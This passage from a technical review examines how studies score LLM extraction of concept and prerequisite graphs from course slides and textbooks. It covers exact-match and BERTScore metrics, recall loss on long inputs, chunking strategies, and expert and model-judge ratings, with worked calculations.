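GPT-3.5 had the highest F1 of the three models but the lowest expert rating. GPT-4o had the highest rating with this prompt and with four of the other five. The experts rated the reference below all 18 combinations of model and prompt, so a program that copied it would get an F1 of 100% and the lowest rating in the study. GPT-4o's precision of 17.9% therefore doesn't mean that the 82% of its concepts that don't match the reference are hallucinations.

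The longest prompt includes "related concepts", and Yang, Ren and colleagues use nearly the same words to describe the dataset's concepts for each course, which serve as the reference. They do not say whether the two lists overlap. If the lists overlap, GPT-3.5 may lead only because it copied more of its prompt than the newer models did.

List length also affects these scores. For any one course, precision divided by recall equals the length of the reference list divided by the length of the model's list. The average scores suggest that GPT-4o returned about twice as many concepts as GPT-3.5 and seven times as many as TF-IDF. TF-IDF's very low recall may be partly due to its short list.

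In a separate task, the models had to pick a course's concepts from a list that mixed them with another course's concepts. GPT-4o scored highest on all four measures. So it could recognise the reference concepts well enough, but tended to produce different ones when it could choose freely.

However, the expert ratings don't show which list is most faithful to the course material. Yang, Ren and colleagues consider it a strength that GPT can produce concepts such as the "bias-variance tradeoff" for a machine learning course whose subtitles never mention it. Such a concept is relevant to the subject, but the material doesn't support it. The highest rating in the study, 3.70, went to the lists GPT-4o produced from the course name alone, using only background knowledge. The experts said they preferred concepts that were not too fine-grained, and a model that hasn't seen the course material tends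 to give broad ones.

Yang, Ren and colleagues also tested prerequisites on 100 pairs of concepts. The models gave each pair a score from −1 to 1, where 1 meant that the first concept is a prerequisite of the second and −1 meant the reverse. The prompt included the rule that a prerequisite cannot run both ways, and software repeated the request if an answer broke it. Like the filter that Medhat and colleagues used, this check misses pairs that a model confidently scores in the wrong direction. GPT-4o did best overall, and more information about the concepts usually helped, though not for every model. The paper shows these results only in a chart without printed values, so its conclusion that GPT "performed strongly" is hard to compare with other results.

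### Scores that reward similar wording

Exact matching counts "coding fundamentals" as an error when the reference has "programming basics". Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, avoid this with BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of words. They gave 13 models the names and descriptions of 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European taxonomy of skills and occupations, and asked for each skill's prerequisites.

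BERTScore normally compares two texts token by token. As Le and Abel write the formula, it takes each skill in the reference $R$, finds the most similar skill in the model's list $G$, and averages these similarities to get recall. Precision works the same way in the other direction:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{g\in G}\text{sim}(r,g)\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{r\in R}\text{sim}(g,r)$$

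F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All 13 models had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.83, with Llama 4 Maverick the highest and Claude 3.5 Haiku the lowest.

An F1 of 0.83 would be excellent if it came from counting matches. But BERTScore has no notion of a failed match. Every skill gets credit for its nearest neighbour on the other list, however far away that is, and the embeddings of unrelated phrases often have a similarity well above zero. Suppose that two unrelated skills typically have a similarity of 0.75 and identical ones have 1. If the two lists are equally long and a quarter of the skills match exactly while the rest have nothing to do with each other, the score is

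$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.75\approx 0.81$$

A completely irrelevant list might still score, for example, 0.75, depending on the embedding model. Le and Abel could have measured this baseline by scoring each model's answers against the reference for a different, randomly chosen skill. Without it, nobody can tell whether 0.83 is far above chance or only a little above it. They also mention exact matching in their evaluation but report no exact-match scores.

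The narrow range also makes the ranking fragile. Le and Abel's second measure turns each whole list into one embedding and compares the embeddings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on this measure but tenth on BERTScore, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks last on it but fourth on BERTScore. Le and Abel take Gemini's result as a sign of surface matching without real understanding, but it could just as well be an artifact of either measure.

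Le and Abel built the reference from ESCO links that mark one skill as essential for another, but a skill can be essential without having to come first in a course. For "supervise correctional procedures", their example lists correctional procedures, legal regulations in corrections, staff management and safety protocols. A prison supervisor needs all four, but may well learn staff management on the job. The links also give no order among the four skills. A model could therefore lose points even if its answers exactly matched how colleges teach the subject.

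### Graphs extracted from course files

The tests so far mostly measure what a model knows about a subject. Two studies from 2026 come closer to real extraction, because the models work with material from a course and experts annotate that same course.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Capture-Calibrate-Coach*, used GPT-5.2 on a 14-week introduction to computing with 23 topics. The model extracted concepts and prerequisites topic by topic and then merged the results, a method they took from a system called Graphusion. Three experts annotated the material independently and settled their differences by discussion. The scores are averages over three runs:

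| Task | F1 without examples in the prompt (%) | F1 with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Prerequisites | 70.2 | 76.2 |

A few worked examples helped the model identify prerequisites but hardly helped it identify concepts. A plausible reason is that "prerequisite" has many competing definitions, and the examples show the model which one the experts used.

Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that language models can "reliably automate" the work, but they also suggest that instructors review the result. The suggestion seems better supported than the conclusion. They report only F1, so the quarter by which the score falls short could come mostly from unsupported triples or mostly from omissions, and a teacher would need to look for different things in each case. With examples in the prompt, prerequisites score slightly higher than concepts, which is odd. They would probably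 score lower if an edge counted only when both of its concepts matched the experts' list. Perhaps the model received the agreed concepts before it looked for edges, or most edges join the well-known concepts that everyone lists.

Li, Chen and colleagues do not report how often the three experts agreed before their discussion. Discussion produces a cleaner reference but hides how many edges were hard to judge. GPT-5.2 did better when it was given the list of concepts and had less to decide, linking test questions to the right concept 89% of the time.

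*Slides2MindMap* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on slides, covering 12,774 slides from 24 university courses in computer science and mathematics. Lecturers and doctoral-level teaching assistants spent over 200 hours drawing a mind map for each course, with 121 concepts on average. The edges run from broader to narrower concepts, or from a whole to its parts. They do not represent prerequisites, so the results are not direct evidence about learning order.

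The matching is looser than in most tests. A model classifies differently worded concepts as the same or different, and an edge counts if the other map connects its two concepts in the right direction, even through intermediate steps. The methods below all use DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoMindMap, Wang and colleagues' own system, lays out the main branches, adds concepts group by group, and then revises the map using GPT-5.4-mini.

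| Method | Concept precision (%) | Concept recall (%) | Edge precision (%) | Edge recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole course in one prompt | 44.8 | 50.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| One slide deck at a time, then merge | 26.5 | 59.6 | 12.8 | 29.2 |
| Titles and other highlights only | 39.6 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 11.9 |
| AutoMindMap | 41.3 | 61.2 | 21.3 | 34.7 |

Even the best method missed almost two fifths of the experts' concepts and two thirds of their edges. Processing the decks one at a time found more concepts than a single prompt did, but the resulting maps averaged 295 concepts, more than twice as many as the experts' maps.

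With the whole course in one prompt, the model found 63% of the concepts directly below the course name but only 43% of those at the fifth level or deeper. A teacher glancing at such a map will recognise the main headings but may not notice how many of the deeper concepts are missing.

### What an unmatched edge means

Wang and colleagues also checked how well people do on their test, which few studies of this kind attempt. For three of the courses, new annotators drew maps from scratch without seeing the originals. Wang and colleagues scored these maps as if a model had made them. All figures are F1 scores in percent, and the score for concepts also takes off points for placing a concept at the wrong depth:

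| Who made the map | Concepts | Edges | Edges between matched concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, whole course in one prompt | 40.7 | 17.5 | 54.0 |
| AutoMindMap | 51.6 | 33.5 | 66.3 |
| New human annotators | 61.6 | 54.7 | 83.7 |

AutoMindMap's edge score of 33.5 out of 100 is about 60% of the new annotators' score of 54.7. The annotators' score also means that a large share of the edges drawn by competent people had no counterpart in the reference, so a mismatch with the reference doesn't prove that a model hallucinated.

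The order of the three is the same in every column, though, and tests against a reference are useful for this kind of comparison. When two methods are tested on the same courses with the same reference and matching rule, the quirks of the reference affect both, so a large gap between their scores usually reflects a real difference. One exception is Yang, Ren and colleagues' longest prompt, where the experts gave the model with the best F1 the lowest rating of the three, probably because the reference list was poor. A badly chosen measure can also make a comparison misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed the running summaries from AutoMindMap, this time with GPT-4.1-mini helping to revise the map, it found 42% of the concepts instead of 57%, yet its score for edges between matched concepts rose from 74.0 to 76.7, because fewer matched concepts are easier to arrange correctly.

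These tests can also find omissions, because they supply a list of what the material contains. If the experts took an edge from the slides and the model's graph has nothing equivalent, the model missed it. The count of omissions is only as accurate as the reference, and a reference built from the experts' general knowledge will make the count include edges that the slides never contained.

An unmatched triple in the model's output is much harder to interpret. It may be an indirect edge, like the one between merge sort and function calls in the worked example. Alzetta and colleagues point out that the usual measures treat such an edge as a disagreement even though it follows from two edges that the experts did list. The triple may also use a synonym that the matching rule missed, or state something on a slide that the experts overlooked. It may be true but absent from the course, which is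 an error only if the graph is meant to mirror the material. Some unmatched triples are plainly false. All of these lower precision by the same amount, so someone has to check each triple against the source to tell them apart.

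## Experiments on long inputs and token limits

When Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the slides of a course in one prompt, it found on average only half of the experts' concepts. The slides fitted in the model's context window, the number of tokens it can handle in one call, so the window's size does not explain the omissions. Models also have a limit on the length of each answer, but in several experiments they began to leave things out long before they reached either limit. Splitting the text into chunks avoids both limits and often makes extraction more complete, but it also separates related concepts.

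### How much text fits in one call

In 2023 the main obstacle was the size of the context window. *Iterative Zero-Shot LLM Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction* (Carta, Piano et al., 2023) used GPT-3.5, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens for input and output combined. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 a page, so GPT-3.5 could process about ten pages if it produced no output. Carta and colleagues therefore had to split every long document into chunks.

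*ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) traces the rapid growth of context windows from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 10 million in Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum answer of 128,000 for all four of the company's current models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 128,000 for that model, and its *Compare models* page lists the same limits for the company's newest top model. The input and the answer still share the window, so GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which leaves room for the longest answer.

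Most teaching material now fits easily in a model's context window. The 24 courses in Wang and colleagues' test average 532 slides each, and slides in Li and colleagues' collection average 66 tokens. At that rate, the text of one course comes to about 35,000 tokens, less than 4% of a current window. A 1,000-page textbook takes about 400,000 tokens, and more if it is full of equations and code. Forty hours of recorded lectures at 150 words a minute contain 360,000 words, or nearly half a million tokens.

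For a textbook, the output limit is tighter than the input limit. The invented merge sort passage states ten triples in about 90 tokens. Suppose a textbook is much less dense, with one triple in every 50 tokens. A 400,000-token book then contains 8,000 triples, and at 20 tokens each they take 160,000 tokens, more than a current model can write in one answer. Including a supporting quotation for every triple would multiply that figure. The experts in Wang and colleagues' study drew course maps with an average of 121 concepts. A map of that size needs only a few thousand tokens, so the output limit matters for exhaustive extraction from a book but not for a course outline.

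### Omissions well inside the window

In *ATOM*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) measured how extraction changes as a text grows. They joined the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about COVID-19 into longer and longer texts and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4 on two separate tasks. The models had to split the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each state one thing, and to extract triples with start and end dates.

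Recall of dated triples fell with length for every model, and recall of atomic facts fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. To keep recall of atomic facts above 0.8, Lairgi and colleagues limited chunks to fewer than 400 tokens, about one page of a textbook or six slides. The instructions added another 1,400 tokens, so the models were omitting information after reading fewer than 2,000 tokens in total, a tiny part of their context windows. Their recall was also consistently lower for dated triples than for atomic facts. Lairgi and colleagues think this is because a model can split sentences by following the surface of the text but has to understand the text to identify entities, relations and dates.

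The exception for Claude Sonnet 4 needs some caution because Lairgi and colleagues used the same model to draft the reference, which human annotators then checked and corrected. They chose it because it had done best on a small sample, so it may really be better at this task. But a reference that began as Claude's output probably splits sentences the way Claude does, which would favour it over the other four models.

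Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, ran a similar test with Llama 3.3-70B. Their texts come from SynthIE, a dataset in which a language model wrote short passages to express facts from the public database Wikidata. Llama had to extract triples using a list of 100 allowed relations. They then made each text 5 and 10 times longer by adding other passages on similar subjects:

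| Text | Entity recall | Triple recall | Triple precision | Triple recall with an optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5 times longer | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 10 times longer | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Precision held steady while recall fell, so the extra length caused omissions, not hallucinations. The model still found nearly all the entities but missed relations between them. A course graph built from this output would have a convincing list of concepts but too few edges, and a teacher who checked only the concepts would not notice the missing edges.

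With ten times the text, the model's recall was 0.43. If the added passages contain about as many triples as the original ones, the model found about seven times as many correct triples, so it did not simply stop after a fixed number. Adding dissimilar or randomly chosen passages had much the same effect, with recall of 0.43 and 0.45 respectively at the same length.

The last column shows results for a prompt optimised by software, which tries many instructions and worked examples and keeps the prompt that scores best on labelled data. The optimised prompt raised F1 at every length, but F1 still fell as the texts got longer. On the longest texts it reached 0.62, the same as the original prompt on texts a tenth as long.

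Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues print only one sample passage, which is 36 words long. If it is typical, the longest texts in this test were only about a page, roughly the length at which Lairgi and colleagues found that recall of atomic facts became a problem.

Lengthening the list of allowed relations from 100 to 800 reduced recall from 0.58 to 0.37 and precision from 0.68 to 0.50, so the model missed more and a larger share of what it extracted was wrong. Course graphs usually have only a handful of relation types, which avoids this problem.

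Neither experiment used teaching material. They used news paragraphs and separate Wikidata passages, whereas the later sentences of a lecture build on earlier ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 400-token figure is a poor guide to chunk size for a current model. Newer tests do not always fill this gap. Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, present a system that builds one graph for a whole scientific paper, but they score it on 111 separate short passages. The result from Wang and colleagues is the best sign that omissions persist when a 2026 model reads a whole course. However, a mind map leaves out minor concepts on purpose, and the model may have left out different ones than the experts did.

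### Splitting a text into single facts

Lairgi and colleagues' solution was to make the pieces as small as possible. Their system first has a model rewrite a text as atomic facts and then extracts triples from those facts. They compared this with extraction straight from single news paragraphs, using GPT-4.1 for the extraction both times. These are the results without the dates:

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
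|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraphs | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.504 |
| Atomic facts | 0.572 | 0.720 | 0.638 |

GPT-4.1 missed about 60% of the reference triples even when given a single paragraph. Splitting the paragraph into atomic facts first recovered more than half of the missing triples. Based on the averages, GPT-4.1 extracted about 40 correct and 20 unmatched triples from the paragraphs for every 100 in the reference, compared with 72 correct and 54 unmatched from the atomic facts. Each additional correct triple therefore came with roughly one additional unmatched triple.

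Lairgi and colleagues explain that a model that has to write self-contained sentences must spell out context that the paragraph leaves implicit, and so it produces "inferred" facts that are plausible but not in the reference. Some of these may be sound inferences, so an unmatched triple is not necessarily an error. The rest are hallucinations introduced before extraction begins, and a later check that compares triples only with the rewritten sentences would miss them.

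Splitting also made the output more stable. Lairgi and colleagues ran the same extraction three times with temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. They compared the later runs with the first by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of statements that two runs share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

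The average similarity between runs was 0.55 and 0.53 for the atomic facts but only 0.21 and 0.22 for the whole paragraphs. If two runs return equally many statements, a similarity of 0.21 means that they share about 35% of their statements, while 0.55 means about 71%. The dates also have to agree, so this test is harder than one on plain triples. For the atomic facts, the test repeats only the extraction from a fixed list, so it leaves out any variation in how the model splits the text. Still, building a graph twice from the same paragraphs would produce two rather different graphs, and a single run is weak evidence of what a model can find in a text.

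In *Data Overdose?*, Elliott, Levitt and colleagues (2025) rewrote 44 medical abstracts in a similar way. Their system also replaces words such as "it" with the name of what they refer to, and adds a fourth field to each triple for its context. In a course graph, this field could record that a dependency holds only for one version of an algorithm. The paper cites an earlier manual check of 408 sentences that GPT-4 had rewritten in this style, which found that 0.7% were unfaithful to the source and 4.9% could not be understood on their own.

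Elliott and colleagues tested their triples by turning each one back into a sentence and comparing its embedding with that of the original sentence. The average similarity was 0.874, and the context field raised it. This shows that the triples kept most of the wording, but a triple with its edge reversed uses nearly the same words as the correct one and could score almost as well.

### What gets lost between chunks

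Carta and colleagues name two problems with chunks. A term can lose its meaning when the chunk does not include the text that explains it, and two related concepts can fall into different chunks, so that the model never sees them together. A third problem, duplicate names, appears when software puts the results back together. All three can arise from two invented excerpts of one course:

> Lecture 2: A function that calls itself is recursive. Every recursive function needs a base case, an input it can handle without calling itself again.

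> Lecture 9: Merge sort splits an array in two, uses the technique from lecture 2 on each half, and merges the results. An array with one element is the base case.

Together, these excerpts support the edge (merge sort, depends on, recursion). The excerpt from lecture 9 does not support it alone, because it does not include the technique's name. A model that receives only that excerpt will either omit the edge or supply it from background knowledge. Background knowledge would not help if the technique were the lecturer's own.

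Lecture 2 defines the base case as part of recursion, but a model that sees only lecture 9 lacks that definition and may well return (base case, part of, merge sort). That triple is defensible by itself. In the finished graph, it hides the fact that students met the idea seven lectures earlier.

Finally, the model may call the same concept "recursive function" in lecture 2 and "recursion" in lecture 9. Suppose another slide in lecture 2 yields (recursive function, depends on, function call). Unless software merges the two names, a study planner that starts from merge sort will stop at "recursion" and won't suggest reviewing function calls, even though every edge is correct.

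Longar, Novak and Grobelnik (2024), in *Creating Local World Models using LLMs*, encountered some of these problems with real textbooks. They split one chapter from each of two textbooks into parts of up to ten pages, following the books' own divisions. They had GPT-4o extract the concepts and prerequisites from each part, then prompted it to merge the results and keep all the concepts. Finally, they compared the graphs with the chapters by hand.

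For the first chapter, an introduction to the mathematics behind deep learning, the merged graph has only 16 nodes. It correctly separates linear algebra, calculus and probability, but it leaves out vectors and matrices and does not connect matrix multiplication to the rest of linear algebra. It includes gradient descent and backpropagation, which the chapter mentions only briefly. The second chapter, on text processing, comes from a longer and denser book. GPT-4o captured the section on regular expressions well, except for the order of teaching, but kept only the most prominent concepts from the sections on tokenization and edit distance.

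Longar and colleagues give no counts and do not say whether GPT-4o lost these details when it read the parts or when it merged them. Merging could have caused the loss, because the merging prompt is itself a long input from which a model can omit things. A developer can check by comparing the number of concepts before and after the merge.

### Ways to reconnect the chunks

The simplest remedy is to let neighbouring chunks overlap. Carta and colleagues point out that larger chunks and larger overlaps make two related entities less likely to end up in different chunks. Overlap works well for a relation that straddles a cut, but it doesn't help with one between lectures 2 and 9. In a course with 14 lectures and 35,000 tokens of slide text, they are about 17,500 tokens apart, so the overlap would have to cover half the course.

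Carta and colleagues also give the model a running summary of everything that came before the current chunk. The model updates it step by step:

$$\text{summary}_i=\text{summarise}(\text{summary}_{i-1},\ \text{chunk}_{i-1})$$

A running summary can carry the definition of recursion from lecture 2 to lecture 9, but only if every update keeps it. With 400-token chunks, there are about 44 updates between the two. If each update has a 99% chance of keeping the definition, it reaches lecture 9 only 64% of the time. With one chunk per lecture, there are seven updates and the figure is 93%. Small chunks help a model miss less of the text in front of it, but they make a running summary less reliable.

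*SLIDE* (Singh, Schmer Galunder and colleagues, 2025) avoids this chain of updates. For each chunk, the system sends a model that chunk with the five before it and the five after it. The model writes a short note on how the chunk fits into its surroundings, and the system attaches the note to the chunk before extraction. Singh and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1-70B on two novels, *Pride and Prejudice* in English and *Bang vir die lewe* in Afrikaans, and counted what the model extracted. For the figures below, the system also asked the model four more times for anything it had missed.

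| Novel and chunk size | Entities without notes | Entities with notes | Relations without notes | Relations with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 1,200 tokens | 345 | 350 (+1%) | 630 | 800 (+27%) |
| English, 2,400 tokens | 172 | 239 (+39%) | 398 | 495 (+24%) |
| Afrikaans, 1,200 tokens | 348 | 512 (+47%) | 435 | 792 (+82%) |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 24% in entities and 39% in relations for English, which seems to swap the two figures for the larger chunks. For Afrikaans, it reports gains of 49% and 82%. Singh and colleagues wrote the notes for both novels in English, and they suggest that the English context helps a model with a language less common in its training data.

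Singh and colleagues counted the added entities and relations but acknowledge that they did not check whether these are correct. Some may be duplicates, since Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice* also appears as Lizzy and Eliza. Because the novel is so famous, the model may also have added facts from its training data, and any mistake in a note can pass into the graph.

Without notes, halving the chunks from 2,400 to 1,200 tokens doubled the number of entities and raised the number of relations by 58%, a bigger gain than the notes brought at either size. Asking the model four more times instead of once added only 17 relations to the 613 it found in the smaller English chunks. The gain from smaller chunks fits the evidence that shorter inputs lead to fewer omissions, but smaller chunks may also have produced more duplicates.

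The notes would still not go back far enough for the merge sort example. Five chunks of 1,200 tokens cover 6,000 tokens, or a little over two lectures, so a note for lecture 9 would use nothing from before lecture 6.

Duplicate names for the same entity also have to be merged. Carta and colleagues first group entities with similar names, types and descriptions, then ask GPT-3.5 which members of each group mean the same thing, because the model was less reliable with long lists. Lairgi and colleagues merge entities by embedding similarity alone and report an F1 of 0.994. Graphiti, a system that gives a language model all the previous entities each time it looks for duplicates, scored 0.959. Lairgi and colleagues attribute the lower score to its growing prompts.

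Both scores come from news text, where names of people and places vary less than a lecturer's terms do. Lairgi and colleagues warn that their method can merge different things with similar names, such as GPT-5 and GPT-3.5. In an algorithms course, it could merge singly and doubly linked lists. No merging step can create the edge from merge sort to recursion if the model did not extract it from either chunk.

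The model has to see both passages at once to find such an edge. AlRabah and colleagues group related chunks from anywhere in the course before asking for relations. How well this works depends on how the software decides that two chunks are related. The excerpts from lectures 2 and 9 share the term "base case", which may be enough to group them. A reader could use the phrase "the technique from lecture 2" to find the right passage, but a comparison of embeddings would probably make little use of it.

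### Reading the whole document at once

Since a course now fits in one call, a developer can also leave it whole. Nautiyal and colleagues tested this for question answering with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a window of 200,000 tokens. In one condition the model read the entire document. In the other it answered the question separately for each chunk, and software kept the first answer that was not blank. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

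| Questions | In chunks | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, single facts | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| TriviaQA, single facts | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, facts to combine | 34.6 | 55.1 |

The first two sets contain 100 questions each, on documents of more than 8,000 tokens, and the small differences are well within chance. Reading in chunks also used 2% more input tokens, so it did not save money. On HotpotQA, where a question may need evidence from two paragraphs, reading the whole document was far better. But those documents average only 1,300 tokens, and Nautiyal and colleagues deliberately cut them into pieces of 256 tokens. They caution against concluding that whole documents are better in general. Still, the result shows how much worse a model can do when a cut separates two pieces of evidence, as happens with merge sort and recursion.

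This is consistent with the finding that recall falls with length. A question specifies what to look for, and one answer is enough. Extraction requires the model to find every relation in the text without that guidance. A model could answer "Does merge sort depend on recursion?" correctly from a whole textbook and still omit that dependency when asked for all prerequisites.

Splitting a document into chunks also gives a model more opportunities to guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an answer for at least two chunks in 70 of the 100 NaturalQuestions documents, although Nautiyal and colleagues say the answer to each question lies in a single passage. Some of the extra answers may come from another mention of the same fact, but others are probably guesses.

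The results from Wang and colleagues' slides fit this pattern. DeepSeek found more of the experts' edges when it read one slide deck at a time than when it read the whole course, but its precision for edges fell by about half. Recall probably rose in part because a mind map links a broad concept to its parts, which a lecturer usually covers in the same lecture. Prerequisites more often link concepts from distant lectures, so splitting up the course could do more harm to a prerequisite graph.

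A developer can give the model the whole course as background and instruct it to extract relations from one chunk only. The model could then use a definition from lecture 2 when it extracts relations from a page of lecture 9. Singh and colleagues ruled out sending the full document with every chunk because it was expensive and long documents exceeded the context window. Neither is much of a problem now for a course's slides. Splitting a 35,000-token course into 88 chunks and sending the whole course with each one takes about 3.1 million input tokens, which costs about $12 at Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5.

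For a textbook split into 1,000 chunks, sending 400,000 tokens of background with each chunk takes 400 million tokens and costs about $1,600 before any discount for repeated text. Sending only the relevant chapter and the book's glossary would be much cheaper. None of these experiments measured how many relations a model finds when given a short passage with a long background, so a developer should first try the method on a few chapters for which a teacher has already listed the prerequisites.

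## Expert ratings of course graphs, and model ratings of the same graphs

Few teachers have a list of their course's prerequisites ready, so many researchers do without a reference graph. They extract a graph, then ask people who know the course, or another language model, whether each concept and triple is right. A rater can accept a synonym or an indirect edge that a scoring program would count as wrong. But most of these studies use few raters and small samples, and raters can judge only what the model returned.

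### How InstructKG uses the way a course is taught

AlRabah and colleagues ran one of the most complete tests of this kind on ordinary course files. Their system, InstructKG, has two relation types, "depends on" and "part of". It relies on the order in which the lecturer introduces concepts and the role of each concept in a passage, two clues that general extractors don't use.

The software sorts the lecture files by the numbers in their names and cuts them into chunks of roughly a page. A model then lists the concepts in each chunk and labels each concept "definition" if the passage explains it, "example" if the passage works through an instance of it, or "assumption" if the passage uses it without teaching it. If a page defines merge sort and assumes students already know recursion, recursion is probably a prerequisite for merge sort.

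Next, the software picks pairs of concepts, some from the same chunk and others from different chunks that it has grouped by similarity. For each pair, the model receives the roles, where the course first introduces each concept, and up to three passages. It labels the pair "depends on", "part of" or neither, and must copy a supporting quotation word for word.

The model can extract a false dependency from the order in which topics are taught. In the paper's example from a database course, the SQL keyword ORDER BY depends on WHERE, and WHERE depends on FROM. But a student can sort rows without knowing how to filter them, so the first dependency may only reflect that the lecturer taught filtering first.

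Edge direction is another weak point. The software puts each pair of names in alphabetical order to avoid asking about it twice, and the prompt allows only a relation from the first name to the second. This works for the edge from merge sort to recursion, but the correct edge from merge sort to arrays runs against the alphabet, so the model can only omit it or reverse it. The edge from WHERE to FROM also runs against the alphabet, so the code may allow both directions, but the paper doesn't explain how.

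### What a relation score of 0.58 means

AlRabah and colleagues tested InstructKG on three university courses: algorithms (222 pages of notes), natural language processing (971 pages of slides and notes) and databases (569 pages of slides). They used three small open models: Llama with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Llama with 8 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion.

AlRabah and colleagues compared their system with two general-purpose ones. KGGen extracts free-form triples and then merges duplicates. EDC, short for "extract, define, canonicalize", also extracts free-form triples, then defines each relation and matches the relation to a fixed list. AlRabah and colleagues converted KGGen's relations to their own two types by comparing embeddings, and gave EDC the definitions of both types.

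A model judge, meaning a language model that rates the output of an extraction system, gave every concept and triple 0, 1 or 2 points after reading retrieved course passages. The paper does not name the judge. These are the average scores with Qwen, as percentages of full marks:

| Method | Concepts: algorithms | Concepts: language | Concepts: databases | Triples: algorithms | Triples: language | Triples: databases |
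|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructKG | 97.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| KGGen | 50.9 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 41.2 | 48.3 | 42.9 |
| EDC | 53.4 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 15.6 |

InstructKG scored far higher than KGGen on concepts and moderately higher on triples. Its lead on triples was less consistent with the smaller models. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, KGGen beat InstructKG on the algorithms course, 38.4 to 34.4.

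A score of 57.6 does not mean that 57.6% of the triples were right, because a triple could earn half marks. The paper's standard deviations make it possible to work out the split. If $f$ is the share of triples with full marks, $h$ the share with half marks, $m$ the mean and $s$ the standard deviation, then

$$m=f+\frac{h}{2},\qquad m^2+s^2=f+\frac{h}{4}$$

$$h=4\,(m-m^2-s^2),\qquad f=m-\frac{h}{2}$$

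For databases, $m=0.576$ and $s=0.356$. The results for InstructKG with Qwen are:

| Course | Full marks | Half marks | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Language | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Databases | 34% | 47% | 19% |

The judge rated only about a third of the triples fully correct. It gave half marks to triples that linked related concepts but had the wrong type or direction, or whose evidence was unclear. A triple with its direction reversed could therefore get the same score as a correct triple with unclear evidence.

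The judge's instructions are also contradictory. They first define "part of" to mean that B is a component of A, then a few lines later that A is a component of B, so the judge could mark down a correct "part of" edge or give full marks to a reversed one. They also assign zero to a relation the passages do not support, but one point when the evidence is insufficient. The same judge scored all three methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

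Relation scores were 10 to 14 points higher for the 14-billion-parameter models than for the 8-billion-parameter models, and AlRabah and colleagues point out that they tested nothing larger. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of what a leading model of late 2026 would achieve with the same method.

### Which parts of InstructKG helped

AlRabah and colleagues credit the role labels for the high concept scores, but in their own ablations, which remove one component at a time, Qwen's concept scores were still between 93.3 and 96.0 without the labels. A more likely cause is the instruction in the extraction prompt to leave out variable names, numbers and code. KGGen has no such instruction, which may explain why it returned the variable name "OPT I".

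For triples, the ablations with Qwen gave these scores:

| Version | Algorithms | Language | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full InstructKG | 48.7 | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| Without grouping of similar chunks | 45.6 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Without role labels | 35.7 | 58.5 | 52.9 |

The largest effect is Qwen's 13-point drop on the algorithms course when role labels are removed, but that figure may be a mistake. The concept score in the same row is 93.29 with a standard deviation of 18.00, which exactly matches the figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on that course. Removing the labels should hardly change Qwen's concepts, since the model extracts them before it assigns roles. The triple score is also close to Llama's 34.9 without role labels. If Llama's numbers were entered in Qwen's row by mistake, the remaining evidence is that role labels raise the score by about 5 points on databases and lower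 it by about 1 on language.

The paper mentions three ablations but reports only two, and neither removes the information about teaching order. Its conclusion that teaching order is a robust clue for prerequisites may be right, but these results don't test it.

### What a sample of 20 can show

AlRabah and colleagues also had an evaluator with expertise in the subject rate 20 concepts and 20 triples for each of two courses, databases and algorithms. The database evaluator judged 90% of the concepts and 75% of the triples correct overall. On the three-point scale, this evaluator rated 14 triples fully correct and 19 at least acceptable. The algorithms evaluator accepted every concept and triple, and rated all 20 concepts and 14 triples fully correct.

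A sample of 20 leaves a lot of room for luck. If $p$ is the share that is correct in a sample of $n$, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval for the share in the whole graph, with $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Correct in the sample | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
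| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
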